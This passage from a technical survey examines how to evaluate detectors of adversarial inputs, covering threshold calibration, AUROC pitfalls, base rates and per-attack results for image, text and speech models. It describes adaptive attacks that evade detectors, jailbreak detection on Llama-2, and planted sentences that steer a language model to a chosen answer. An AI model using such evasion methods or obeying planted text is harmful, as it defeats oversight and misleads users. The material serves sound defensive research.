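If the threshold is adjusted to suit the test attacks, the deployed detector can't be expected to match the measured detection rate, because the defender doesn't know in advance which attacks it will face. Choosing the direction of the score to suit the test attacks creates the same problem. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), which tests detectors of documents planted in the text that a language model retrieves, reports an AUROC of 0.000 for one score. Reversing the score would have made it perfect, but the experimenters didn't, because that would have tuned the detector on the attack. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) reports AUROCs for PGD under both assumptions, that attacks raise uncertainty and that they lower it. Reporting both helps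 show how an attack behaves, but the higher AUROC shouldn't be taken as the performance of a detector whose direction must be fixed in advance.

The tester also has to separate the attacks that changed the label from those that failed. Kalita and Singh's consistency score measures how stable a prediction is under mild alterations such as blurring. When they ran an attack designed to keep the prediction stable, the score's AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks had changed the label. An AUROC over a mixed group of attacks is the average of the AUROCs of its parts, weighted by their sizes. If the score had ranked every successful attack as more suspicious than every clean image, and the failed attacks had an AUROC of 0.03, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.09. The overall AUROC therefore gives almost no information about how well the score detects successful attacks.

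An attack can do harm without fooling the classifier if it sets off false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) alters text so that the classifier still labels it correctly but the detector flags it. This raised the false alarm rates of three text detectors to between 12% and 80%.

A useful summary is the share of attempts that both change the label and escape detection, which Yun and colleagues call the joint success rate. If an attack changes the label 90% of the time and the detector catches 80% of those cases, the joint success rate is 18%. An attack that always escapes detection but changes the label only 6% of the time has a lower rate, 6%.

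### One threshold or two

A one-sided threshold flags only inputs with high impurity, so its false alarms fall on ambiguous clean inputs. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) makes the same point about entropy and adds that adversarial examples tend to lower the entropy of the output. A one-sided threshold misses the examples that do, so a two-sided detector also flags inputs with unusually low impurity.

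The second threshold adds false alarms, so keeping the total rate at 5% means splitting it between the two, for example by flagging the top 2.5% and the bottom 2.5% of clean scores. Raising the upper threshold from the 95th to the 97.5th percentile lets through some attacks that stop near a decision boundary. The lower threshold flags the clean inputs on which the classifier is most certain, mostly easy cases that it gets right, such as a sharp photograph of a stop sign taken from the front.

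Rounding makes the lower threshold harder to set. If the computer stores the maximum probability as exactly 1 for 30% of clean inputs, those inputs all have an impurity of 0, and a threshold can only flag all of them or none. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) uses the largest logit instead, which can keep growing after the probability has reached 1. For each class, it sets an upper limit at the third quartile of the logits plus $k$ times the interquartile range, the distance between the first and third quartiles. With $k = 1.5$, this flagged 1.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.7% to 1.2% of clean ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. With $k = 3$, it flagged at most 0.07%. These rates include the training images used to set the limits, so they are probably a little low for new data.

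Such a limit takes little computation, but it catches only attacks that overshoot the normal range. In the road-sign example, the doubled shift gave the wrong label a probability of 95.8%. If clean signs often get 99%, a probability of 95.8% is neither unusually low nor unusually high.

### What AUROC leaves out

Suppose every adversarial example scores higher than 92% of clean inputs and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but the detector catches none of the adversarial examples at a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, and all of them at one that allows 9%. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar case among detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a language model break its rules. Most of these detectors use a model's internal signals instead of its output distribution, but the same statistics apply. Against attacks that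 add a suffix to the prompt, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on the model Llama-2. It caught 11.4% of the attacks with 5.4% false alarms, and all of them with 7.6%.

As *VoteAlign* (2026) notes, attacks go undetected at low false alarm rates when their scores overlap with the highest scores of clean inputs, and calibrating the threshold doesn't reduce this overlap.

A single AUROC also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.105 against PGD with a budget of 4/255. If a test set held one such attack for every nine on which the score reached 0.98, the overall AUROC would be 0.89, which would hide the poor result against PGD. An AUROC of 0.5 could mean that half the attacks leave the classifier less certain than any clean input does and the other half leave it more certain, in which case a two-sided detector would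 catch them all. Testers should therefore report each attack separately, at a stated false alarm rate. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the jailbreak detector above caught 96.3% of one family of attacks on Llama-2 and 3.4% of another.

Some papers also report the false alarm rate at 95% detection. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the attacks, then measures the share of clean inputs it flags. This rate can differ a lot even when AUROCs are close. Granese and colleagues saw this when they used DOCTOR's impurity score to detect ordinary classification errors instead of attacks. Its AUROCs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, were less than 0.02 apart, but catching 95% of the errors meant rejecting 17.9% of correct predictions on CIFAR-10 and 38.6% on SVHN.

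The measure is useful for comparing detectors, but a defender can't use it to set a threshold, because doing so requires knowing which inputs are bad. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) makes this point about detectors of corrupted training labels. In that paper, a rule that didn't require knowing which labels were bad caught 91.3% of them in one test and 67.7% in another.

### How many alarms are real

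Neither AUROC nor the detection and false alarm rates depend on how common attacks are, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are successful attacks, and the detector has 95% detection and 5% false alarms. It flags 950 attacks and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs. Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. In general, if attacks make up a share $\pi$ of inputs, the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

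$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% with no loss of detection.

In practice, a stricter threshold also lowers the detection rate. When Yun and colleagues tested their detector against FGSM, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% cut the detection rate from 86.8% to 57.7%. With 1,000 adversarial examples among a million inputs, the stricter setting would produce 577 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so 5.5% of the alarms would be real.

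Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much more common than the other, and they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate. Using maximum probability to spot errors on handwritten digits gave an AUROC of 0.97, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.48 because 1.7% of the predictions were wrong.

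The best threshold depends on the expected share of attacks. Yun and colleagues compare thresholds by the accuracy of the whole system. A clean input counts as a success if the classifier gets it right and the detector doesn't flag it. An attacked input counts as a success if the classifier gets it right or the detector flags it. Of the seven false alarm rates they list for FGSM, 1% gave the highest accuracy when attacks made up at most 10% of inputs, and 10% was best when attacks made up half.

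Their figures also imply that a detector can lower overall accuracy. If 1% of inputs are attacks, accuracy is 91.6% with the strictest threshold and 91.8% with no detector. The detector improves accuracy only when attacks exceed roughly 1.5% of inputs. This comparison treats a refused clean input and a missed attack as equally bad, so a system in which missed attacks do far more harm would benefit from a detector at lower attack shares.

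### When the clean data change

The calibration rule works only while new clean inputs resemble the calibration set. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false alarms on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then altered clean images in ways that involved no attacker:

| Change to the clean images | False alarms, original threshold | False alarms, recalibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
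| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

An output score can also cause false alarms, since noise that makes a classifier less certain raises impurity even without an attack. Noisy speech recordings pose a similar problem.

A threshold set on curated data can also produce more false alarms on inputs from real users. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on curated prompts, then applied them to prompts that people had sent to chatbots. For one detector, the false alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2% across four language models.

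Recalibrating on the new data restores the intended false alarm rate, but the detector may then catch fewer attacks. With a threshold set on curated prompts, that detector caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families on Llama-2, but it exceeded the intended false alarm rate on real users' prompts. When the threshold was set on real users' prompts, the average fell to 57.0%.

It is better to include the expected variation in the calibration data from the start. In a related analysis, Yun and colleagues found that a threshold calibrated only on noisy images flagged 65.6% of cropped ones, while calibrating on a pool of cropped, flipped and noisy images kept false alarms between 4.3% and 5.6% on all three. Recalibrating on live traffic also requires keeping attacks out of the sample, because high-scoring attacks would raise the threshold.

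### What to do with a flagged input

The simplest response to an alarm is to refuse the input, which works if the system has a safe fallback. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) assumes that the service has one. Refusal also lets attackers deny service to legitimate users merely by triggering the alarm.

Sending the input to a person suits settings such as radiology, where someone can look at the scan again, but the workload limits its use. At 30 seconds each, the 50,900 alarms in the example would take about 424 hours to review, and over 98% of the alarms would be false. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which studies alarms about changing data, warns that engineers who get too many alerts start to ignore them or switch them off.

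A third option is to run a second check only on the inputs that the first detector flags. If it flags 5% of inputs, a consistency check that takes 8 to 15 times as much computation as a single pass would add roughly 40% to 75% to the total. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real alarms and clears 95% of the false ones. That leaves 855 real alarms and about 2,500 false ones, so about a quarter are real. The gain will be smaller if the two detectors tend to flag the same clean inputs.

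The second check runs only on inputs that the first detector flags, so it cannot catch an attack that the first detector misses. Against PGD with a budget of 2/255, Kalita and Singh's consistency score had an AUROC of 0.829, while maximum probability did worse than guessing. The consistency score takes more computation, but it was most useful on the confident attacks that a threshold on maximum probability would tend to miss. Catching those attacks requires running it on confident inputs as well, which gives up most of the saved computation and adds more false alarms.

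## Testing the score on each type of attack

How well impurity detects an attack depends mostly on how far past the decision boundary the attacker goes. When two classes hold nearly all the probability, the gap between their logits determines the impurity. If the wrong class leads by $\kappa$, its probability is $e^\kappa/(1 + e^\kappa)$, and

$$G = \frac{2e^\kappa}{(1 + e^\kappa)^2} = \frac{1}{1 + \cosh \kappa}$$

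| Lead of the wrong class, $\kappa$ | Its probability | Impurity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00009 |

With the threshold at 0.2, the detector flags such an input only if the lead is below about 2.06. In the road-sign example, the clean stop sign has an impurity of 0.121. The shift of 0.01 raises it to 0.508, and the doubled shift lowers it to 0.081. With any threshold between 0.121 and 0.508, the detector flags the smaller attack but not the clean sign. Any threshold low enough to flag the larger attack also flags the clean sign.

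### Attacks that stop at the boundary

DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ and the Boundary Attack produce inputs whose top two classes have nearly equal probability. The Gini impurity is then about 0.5 if those two classes share all the probability, and higher if other classes have some too. Either way, it is far above the threshold if the classifier is confident about most clean inputs.

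The high DeepGini score fits this, as does another experiment. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a mask across each image and measures the entropy of the classifier's confidence. Four of the nine attacks produced examples whose entropy closely resembled that of clean images: BIM, PGD and their relatives APGD and PIFGSMPP. All four repeat a gradient step many times. DeepFool, JSMA and the single-step FGSM were among the other five. Because the images are masked, the entropy reflects how fragile a prediction is as well as how uncertain it was before masking.

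Attacks that stop early are harder for detectors that look for traces of the alteration, because they change the image so little. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) notes that DeepFool makes smaller changes than FGSM or JSMA. In the MEAD experiments on CIFAR-10, Granese and colleagues tested a detector that checks whether an image has the pixel statistics of a natural photograph. Its AUROC was 0.968 against PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 2, but only 0.570 against DeepFool. A detector that uses the density of clean data in the network's last hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.998 against the same PGD attack and 0.671 against DeepFool. Impurity depends only on the output that the change produces, not on the size of the change, so it should be most useful against the attacks on which these detectors do worst.

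Boundary attacks can still escape detection if the clean data are hard to classify. An exact tie between two classes has an impurity of 0.5, but with a thousand classes impurity can reach 0.999. Suppose a thousand-class classifier gives 8% of clean photographs an impurity above 0.5 because it spreads probability over several breeds of dog. A threshold that allows 5% false alarms is then above 0.5, so it misses a tie between two classes. The margin between the two highest probabilities would catch the tie unless more than 5% of clean photographs were equally close to one.

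### Attacks that keep raising the wrong class

PGD continues after the label has changed. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh measured how this affects a score based on the output. They used 14 public networks that others had trained on CIFAR-10, from five families of architecture. In each of three runs per network, they attacked a different sample of 500 test images, using non-adaptive PGD with a random start and ten steps, each a quarter of the budget. The $L_\infty$ budgets were 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 of the full colour range.

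Their consistency score, mentioned earlier, uses six mild alterations of the image: a rotation by 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. If $S$ is the share of altered copies that keep the original label, and $D$ is the average change in maximum probability, the score is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

If five of the six copies keep the label and the maximum probability changes by 0.10 on average, the score is about 0.87. A low score suggests that the input is adversarial. Before running the attacks, Kalita and Singh predicted in writing that consistency would detect them better than maximum probability or the margin.

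| Score | AUROC at 2/255 | AUROC at 4/255 | AUROC at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 |
| Consistency, all six alterations | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Embedding drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The prediction held in all 42 runs at every budget. At 8/255, a randomly chosen attacked image had a lower maximum probability than a randomly chosen clean one only about 2% of the time. The energy score, which is computed from the logits and depends mostly on the largest one, did no better. The same networks were usually less confident on unfamiliar images, however. Maximum probability separated photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had been trained on, from clean CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.890.

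The result at 2/255 is less extreme, probably because more attacks fail or end near the decision boundary at a small budget. Failed attacks can't explain the results at the larger budgets. In a related test on four of the networks, PGD with 20 steps instead of ten changed the label of 98% of images at 4/255 and nearly all at 8/255.

An inequality that Kalita and Singh proved helps to explain why consistency works here when maximum probability doesn't. Let $\gamma$ be the top logit's lead over the second, and $\Delta$ the change in the whole set of logits when the image is altered. The alteration can change the label only if

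$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

With a lead of 6, for example, the logits must move by at least 4.2. Among clean images with similar leads, the size of this movement barely helped predict whether the classifier was right (AUROC 0.515), so the consistency score added little to the lead. An attacked image can have a large lead that depends on a fine pattern of pixel changes. Blurring or compressing the image removes part of that pattern, which moves the logits a long way. Faint noise leaves most of the pattern in place, which is probably why the noise-only score failed almost as badly as maximum probability at the larger budgets.

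Embedding drift was the best detector in the study at every budget, ahead of the consistency score. It uses the same altered copies as the consistency score, but it measures how far they move the activations of the network's last hidden layer instead of checking the label. A larger budget can push an image so far into the wrong class that mild alterations no longer change the label, even though they still change the hidden layer's activations. The Mahalanobis distance needs no altered copies, and it improved as the budget grew. It measures how far an image's activations are from those of the training data, allowing for how much the training data vary in each direction. Someone who can read the network's hidden layers therefore has better options against PGD than any score based on the output.

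Kalita and Singh also tested an adaptive attack on four of the networks. It raised the loss on the true label minus $\lambda$ times a penalty for instability under the six alterations. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the attack computed gradients as if compression left the image unchanged.

| Budget | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Labels changed | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
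| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can fool the network or keep its prediction stable, but can rarely do both. The trade-off looks milder in the results for $\lambda = 1$, where the attack still changed 86% of labels at 8/255. The AUROC of 0.67 includes failed attacks. For successful attacks alone, it would be between about 0.62, if every failed attack ranked as more suspicious than every clean image, and about 0.78 (0.67/0.86), if every failed attack ranked as less suspicious. Even 0.78 is modest for a detector that needs seven forward passes. They tried only one adaptive objective and do not claim that the score is robust.

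### From maximum probability to impurity

The PGD results are for maximum probability, but the earlier bounds show that impurity ranks inputs in nearly the same order when confidence is high. An impurity detector should therefore fail about as badly as maximum probability at 4/255 and 8/255, where most attacks made the networks very confident.

At 2/255 the classifier will probably be less confident in some of the wrong labels, which gives the other classes more influence on impurity. The AUROC could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 0.370.

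Software testing researchers who rank test inputs raised a similar objection to DeepGini. Rankings based on output probabilities can put the network's mistakes first on ordinary data, but they can become much less effective when the test set includes adversarial inputs. One alternative was mutation-based ranking, which makes many small changes to the input or the network and prioritizes inputs whose predictions change. The consistency score works in a similar way. The objection and the high score that Feng and colleagues reported for impurity can both be correct if their attacks left the network uncertain.

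### After the probability has reached 1

An attack can keep raising the wrong class's logit after the computer has rounded that class's probability to 1. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) shows this with a photograph of an arctic fox and a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network labelled three altered versions of the photograph "radio", each with a stored probability of 1, but the logits for "radio" were about 100, 500 and 4,000. No genuine photograph in the validation set produced a logit above about 52 for any class, or above about 23 for "radio".

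All three versions have the same output distribution, with an impurity of 0, although their logits differ by a factor of 40. Ozbulak and colleagues did not limit how much the image could change, so an attacker who must keep the change invisible may not reach such logit values.

In the same paper they raised the logits of two wrong classes together, pushing harder on whichever was behind. The network's confidence in the leading class then stayed near 0.6 while both logits grew. As the attack went on, more of the examples also fooled a second network, so someone who judged the attack's strength by the classifier's confidence would be misled. The low confidence doesn't hide the attack from an impurity detector, because probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an impurity of 0.48, close to the 0.5 of a tie. Raising more classes equally makes the impurity higher still, at $1 - 1/j$ for $j$ level classes.

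The interquartile-range limits described earlier can catch attacks that push a logit beyond its normal range. Ozbulak and colleagues (2019) ran 100 steps of BIM and of the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 40$ on 1,000 images. Confidence reached 100% after a few steps, and the logits kept rising afterward.

They then set each class's limit just high enough to flag no genuine image, generated 500 adversarial examples per class, and recorded the highest logit that any of them reached. They report what percentage of the range from zero to that logit was above the limit. The average was 26% for handwritten digits, 68% for CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% for three ImageNet networks. These aren't detection rates, although their table lists them as the approximate share of adversarial examples detected. If the limit is 50 and the most extreme attack reaches 200, the figure is 75%, even if every other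 attack stays below 50 and goes undetected.

Kalita and Singh's results for attacks with small budgets suggest that an upper limit on the logits should be much more useful at 8/255 than at 2/255. At 8/255, the energy score's AUROC of 0.022 means that the attacked image had more extreme logits in about 98% of pairs of one attacked and one clean image. At 2/255, this was true in only 63% of pairs. The limit's detection rate would also depend on how many attacked images exceed the largest clean logits.

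Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the limit can easily avoid it by adding a constraint that keeps the logits below it. They present the method as a first check that takes little computation and runs before other defences.

### Attacks that maximise impurity

Most attacks either make the true label less likely or make a chosen wrong label more likely. The MEAD experiments added attacks with other objectives, including one designed to raise the impurity itself. Below, $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the probabilities on the original and altered inputs, and $y$ is the true label.

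| Objective | Quantity the attacker maximises |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p'_y$ |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i / p'_i)$ |
| Fisher-Rao distance | $2 \arccos \sum_i \sqrt{p_i p'_i}$ |
| Gini impurity | $1 - \sqrt{\sum_i p_i'^2}$ |

Cross-entropy is the usual attack objective. The Kullback-Leibler and Fisher-Rao objectives move the output away from what it was on the original input. The Gini objective only spreads the probability out, regardless of which label is right. Its formula includes a square root that ordinary Gini impurity lacks, but both rank outputs in the same order.

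Spreading the probability fools a classifier less reliably, because an image near a tie can end up on either side of the boundary. On CIFAR-10, with the largest $L_1$ budget (which limits the sum of all the changes), PGD changed the label of 95% of images when it used cross-entropy and 70% when it used Gini impurity. In the toy problem with two clouds of points, lowering the classifier's accuracy to 50% took a budget of 5 with the Gini objective, but only 1.2 with cross-entropy.

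Granese and colleagues also trained a detector on the toy problem. After training on cross-entropy attacks, its accuracy was 71% on attacks of the same kind and 62% on Gini attacks. After training on Gini attacks, its accuracy was 87% on Gini attacks and 63% on cross-entropy attacks. Training on both gave 79.8% on Gini attacks and 66.3% on cross-entropy attacks. A detector trained on attacks with one objective may therefore learn only where the examples made with that objective lie.

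MEAD also introduces a stricter way to count detections. For each clean input, the experimenters run a group of attacks with the same norm and budget, and discard those that fail to change the predicted label. The detector gets credit only if it catches every remaining attack. If three attacks succeed on an image and the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each, it gets credit 73% of the time. This measures performance against someone who can try several attacks and use whichever one the detector misses.

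They tested five detectors on CIFAR-10. None of them uses impurity:

- Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output on the image with its output on simplified copies, such as smoothed ones.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how an input's neighbours are arranged in the network's hidden layers.
- Kernel density with model uncertainty combines the density of clean data around the input with an estimate of the network's uncertainty.
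- Natural scene statistics is the detector based on pixel statistics mentioned above.
- MagNet checks how well a second network, trained on clean images, can reconstruct the input.

The results for PGD under the $L_1$ norm, averaged over seven budgets, were:

| Detector | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, Gini | False alarms at 95% detection, cross-entropy | False alarms at 95% detection, Gini | False alarms at 95% detection, all four objectives |
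|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.928 | 0.735 | 25.1% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.696 | 0.889 | 82.1% | 49.9% | 95.4% |
| Kernel density with uncertainty | 0.700 | 0.743 | 88.6% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| Natural scene statistics | 0.674 | 0.678 | 75.7% | 78.2% | 81.6% |
| MagNet | 0.498 | 0.501 | 93.5% | 93.2% | 93.7% |

The top two detectors switch places when only the attacker's objective changes. Feature squeezing is far ahead on cross-entropy attacks, but local intrinsic dimensionality is well ahead on Gini attacks.

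Granese and colleagues suggest that detectors trained only on clean data, such as feature squeezing, misclassify inputs near the boundary as clean. A simpler reason may also be that feature squeezing usually measures the total change in the class probabilities when an image is simplified. If simplifying restores the right label with full confidence, the total depends on where the image started. For an image misclassified with full confidence, one class loses a probability of 1 and another gains 1, for a total change of 2. For an image at a tie between the two classes, each probability changes by only one half, for a total of 1. The Gini attack can therefore halve this change without making the alteration any harder to undo.

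Under the $L_2$ norm, local intrinsic dimensionality did better on Gini attacks than on cross-entropy attacks, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.737, but under the $L_\infty$ norm it did worse, with 0.713 against 0.757. The $L_\infty$ groups contain FGSM, BIM, PGD and sometimes a further attack, so the detector had to catch more attacks on each image.

Most detectors score worse under the stricter rule, and local intrinsic dimensionality becomes nearly useless when it must catch all four objectives. Feature squeezing does slightly better on all four than on Gini alone because the two figures cover different images. If the Gini attack fails on an image while the other three succeed and the detector catches them, the image counts as a success for the detector in the combined test but is left out of the Gini test.

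MEAD didn't test an impurity detector, so its results don't show how well one would detect attacks that maximise impurity. Those attacks should be the easiest for it to detect, since they raise the number it measures. In the table, feature squeezing did well mostly on attacks that make the classifier confident, which an impurity detector fails to detect. The main reason to combine detectors is that they can have opposite weaknesses, as these two do.

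### Text: broken characters and planted sentences

Text attacks show a similar split, even when the attacker doesn't follow gradients. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, November 2026) tested 81 edits on Laya, an open model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in one forward pass. Laya works like a classifier whose classes can change from one question to the next, so the usual output scores apply.

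The edits were of two broad kinds. Character edits change how the text is encoded without targeting a particular wrong answer, for example by inserting invisible spaces or replacing Latin letters with similar-looking Cyrillic ones. Planted sentences push the model towards a chosen option, for example with a claim that a senior reviewer has already confirmed it.

Khan and P made these edits to 566 synthetic items and compared several signals that could reveal a successful attack. Besides maximum probability, the margin and entropy, they tried reversing the order of the options, removing one sentence at a time, and deleting every option name from the text (name ablation) to see how far the answer shifted. The AUROCs below measure how well each signal separates successfully attacked items from the same items without the attack, on a version of Laya that they had fine-tuned. They did not use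 the sentence attacks in the table when designing their defences.

| Signal | New sentence attacks | Unusual characters and long neutral filler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Disagreement when the options are reversed | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Name ablation | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Removing one sentence | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Maximum probability did best on the edits that damage the text. Inserting an invisible space after every character made the fine-tuned model get 72% of its previously correct answers wrong. Across the character edits, the share of correct answers lost closely tracked the increase in the number of tokens, the pieces the model divides its input into (the rank correlation was 0.96). A text broken into unfamiliar pieces gives the model little evidence for any option, which would explain why its output becomes less certain.

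Planted sentences give the model evidence for a specific wrong option. When new wordings of a direct command succeeded, the median probability of the attacker's option was 0.97, and 69% of these answers had a probability above 0.9. A system that sent only low-confidence answers to a person would accept most of these without review. Using impurity instead would have the same problem, because impurity can't exceed 0.06 when the top probability is 0.97. Yin and colleagues found a similar result when they continued ordinary word-swapping attacks until the classifier was confident.

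Name ablation works on planted sentences because most of them mention the option they promote, so deleting the name shifts the answer. Character edits mention no option, so there is no name to delete, and the AUROC of 0.46 is close to guessing.

The results at a fixed threshold were weaker than one might expect from the AUROCs. Khan and P set each threshold to allow 5% false alarms on one group of clean items, then tested it on an unfamiliar set of options and on texts in other languages. Maximum probability caught 45% of the held-out attacks, but its false alarm rate was 15%. Name ablation caught 67% with 8% false alarms. On the model before fine-tuning, maximum probability caught only 16% of the held-out attacks, with 4% false alarms.

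They also withheld the most suspicious 20% of answers from a mixture of clean and attacked items. This raised accuracy on the remaining answers from 67.7% to 73.4% when they ranked suspicion by maximum probability, and to 79.5% when they ranked it by name ablation. The texts were synthetic, language models wrote the labels, and the attackers did not account for the detector. The contrast between the two kinds of attack is more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact rates, because it appeared in both the original and the fine-tuned model.

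### Expected and measured results by attack type

| Attack type | Expected impurity | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the boundary: DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner with $\kappa = 0$, Boundary Attack | About 0.5 or higher; caught unless many clean inputs are equally uncertain | No separate impurity result here; DeepGini scored 0.991 on a mixture that included Carlini-Wagner |
| PGD, budget 2/255 | Often below that of clean images | Maximum probability: AUROC 0.370 |
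| PGD, budgets 4/255 and 8/255 | Close to 0; missed | Maximum probability: AUROC 0.105 and 0.023 |
| Continues after the probability rounds to 1 | 0; missed, though the logits may be abnormal | Logits of 100 to 4,000, against at most about 52 for genuine photographs |
| Raises two wrong classes together | About 0.48; usually caught | Confidence stayed near 0.6; no detector tested |
| Maximises impurity | High; caught | No impurity detector tested; feature squeezing 0.735, local intrinsic dimensionality 0.889 ($L_1$ norm) |
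| Text: unusual characters and neutral filler | Raised; often caught | Maximum probability: AUROC 0.84 |
| Text: planted sentences | Often low; many missed | Maximum probability: AUROC 0.69; name ablation 0.95 |

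## Applying the scores to speech recognition

A speech recogniser returns many output distributions for one recording, so a detector has to condense them into a single score. The choice of method matters because the output of a recogniser under attack may be uncertain throughout the recording, for a moment, or not at all.

### One distribution per time step

A recogniser outputs text as tokens, which can be characters or longer pieces of words. At each time step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some recognisers produce one distribution for each short slice of audio. If the most likely tokens for five successive slices were "s", "s", "t", "o" and "p", a decoding algorithm would merge the repeated "s" and output "stop". Other recognisers produce one distribution for each token they output. Either way, each time step is an ordinary classification, so its entropy or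 maximum probability can be computed.

Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried this on a recogniser for strings of spoken digits. They scored each recording by its highest entropy at any time step. They fitted a normal distribution to the scores of 1,000 clean recordings and flagged any recording whose score was improbable under it. For the attacks, they used PGD to make the recogniser output digits of the attacker's choice. With an ordinary network, the AUROC was 0.989 at a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 0.997 at 0.02.

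They also tried three kinds of network that give several predictions for each input: an ensemble of five networks, a network that switches off random neurons on each of 100 runs, and a Bayesian network that draws its weights at random. Such networks allow measures of uncertainty based on how much the predictions differ, but these measures were erratic. At the larger budget, mutual information (the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones) had an AUROC of 0.993 on the ensemble and 0.498 on the network with random dropout. Entropy had an AUROC between 0.978 and 0.998 on every network at both budgets, and the ordinary network did about as well as the other three.

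Entropy detected PGD surprisingly well here, given that PGD made image classifiers confident in wrong labels. The likely reason is that an attack on a photograph has to control only one classification, while an attack on a recording has to control one at every time step with the same added noise. If the model remains uncertain at even one step, the maximum entropy over all steps will be high. Däubener and colleagues did not test this explanation, or test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

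### Twenty-four scores

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, extended the idea to recognisers with large vocabularies, of 32 to 21,128 tokens. They measured six characteristics at each time step:

- the entropy of the output distribution
- the maximum probability
- the minimum probability
- the median probability, which is the probability of the token in the middle of the ranking
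- the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this step's distribution and the next one's
- the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the same two distributions.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetrical version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $M$ is the average of distributions $p$ and $q$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, M)$$

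The researchers included the divergences because speech changes gradually from one slice to the next, and they expected added noise to make the output change more between slices.

They took the mean, median, maximum or minimum of a characteristic over all time steps to get one score per recording. Suppose a recording has five steps with entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5. The mean is 0.4, the median 0.1, the maximum 1.5 and the minimum 0.1. The one uncertain step determines the maximum but has no effect on the median.

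Six characteristics and four ways of combining them make 24 scores. The AUROCs below, averaged over seven recognisers, measure how well each score separates Carlini-Wagner attacks from clean recordings on validation data.

| Characteristic | Mean over time | Median over time | Maximum over time | Minimum over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.770 |
| Median probability | 0.987 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.824 |
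| Maximum probability | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.776 | 0.952 |
| Minimum probability | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.775 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.916 | 0.671 | 0.832 | 0.707 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.672 | 0.637 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

The lowest entropy and the highest maximum probability detect attacks poorly because both measure the recogniser's most confident moment, and nearly every recording, attacked or not, has a confident moment. The divergences are mostly weaker than the other characteristics, possibly in part because clean speech also produces a large divergence whenever the recogniser moves confidently from one token to another.

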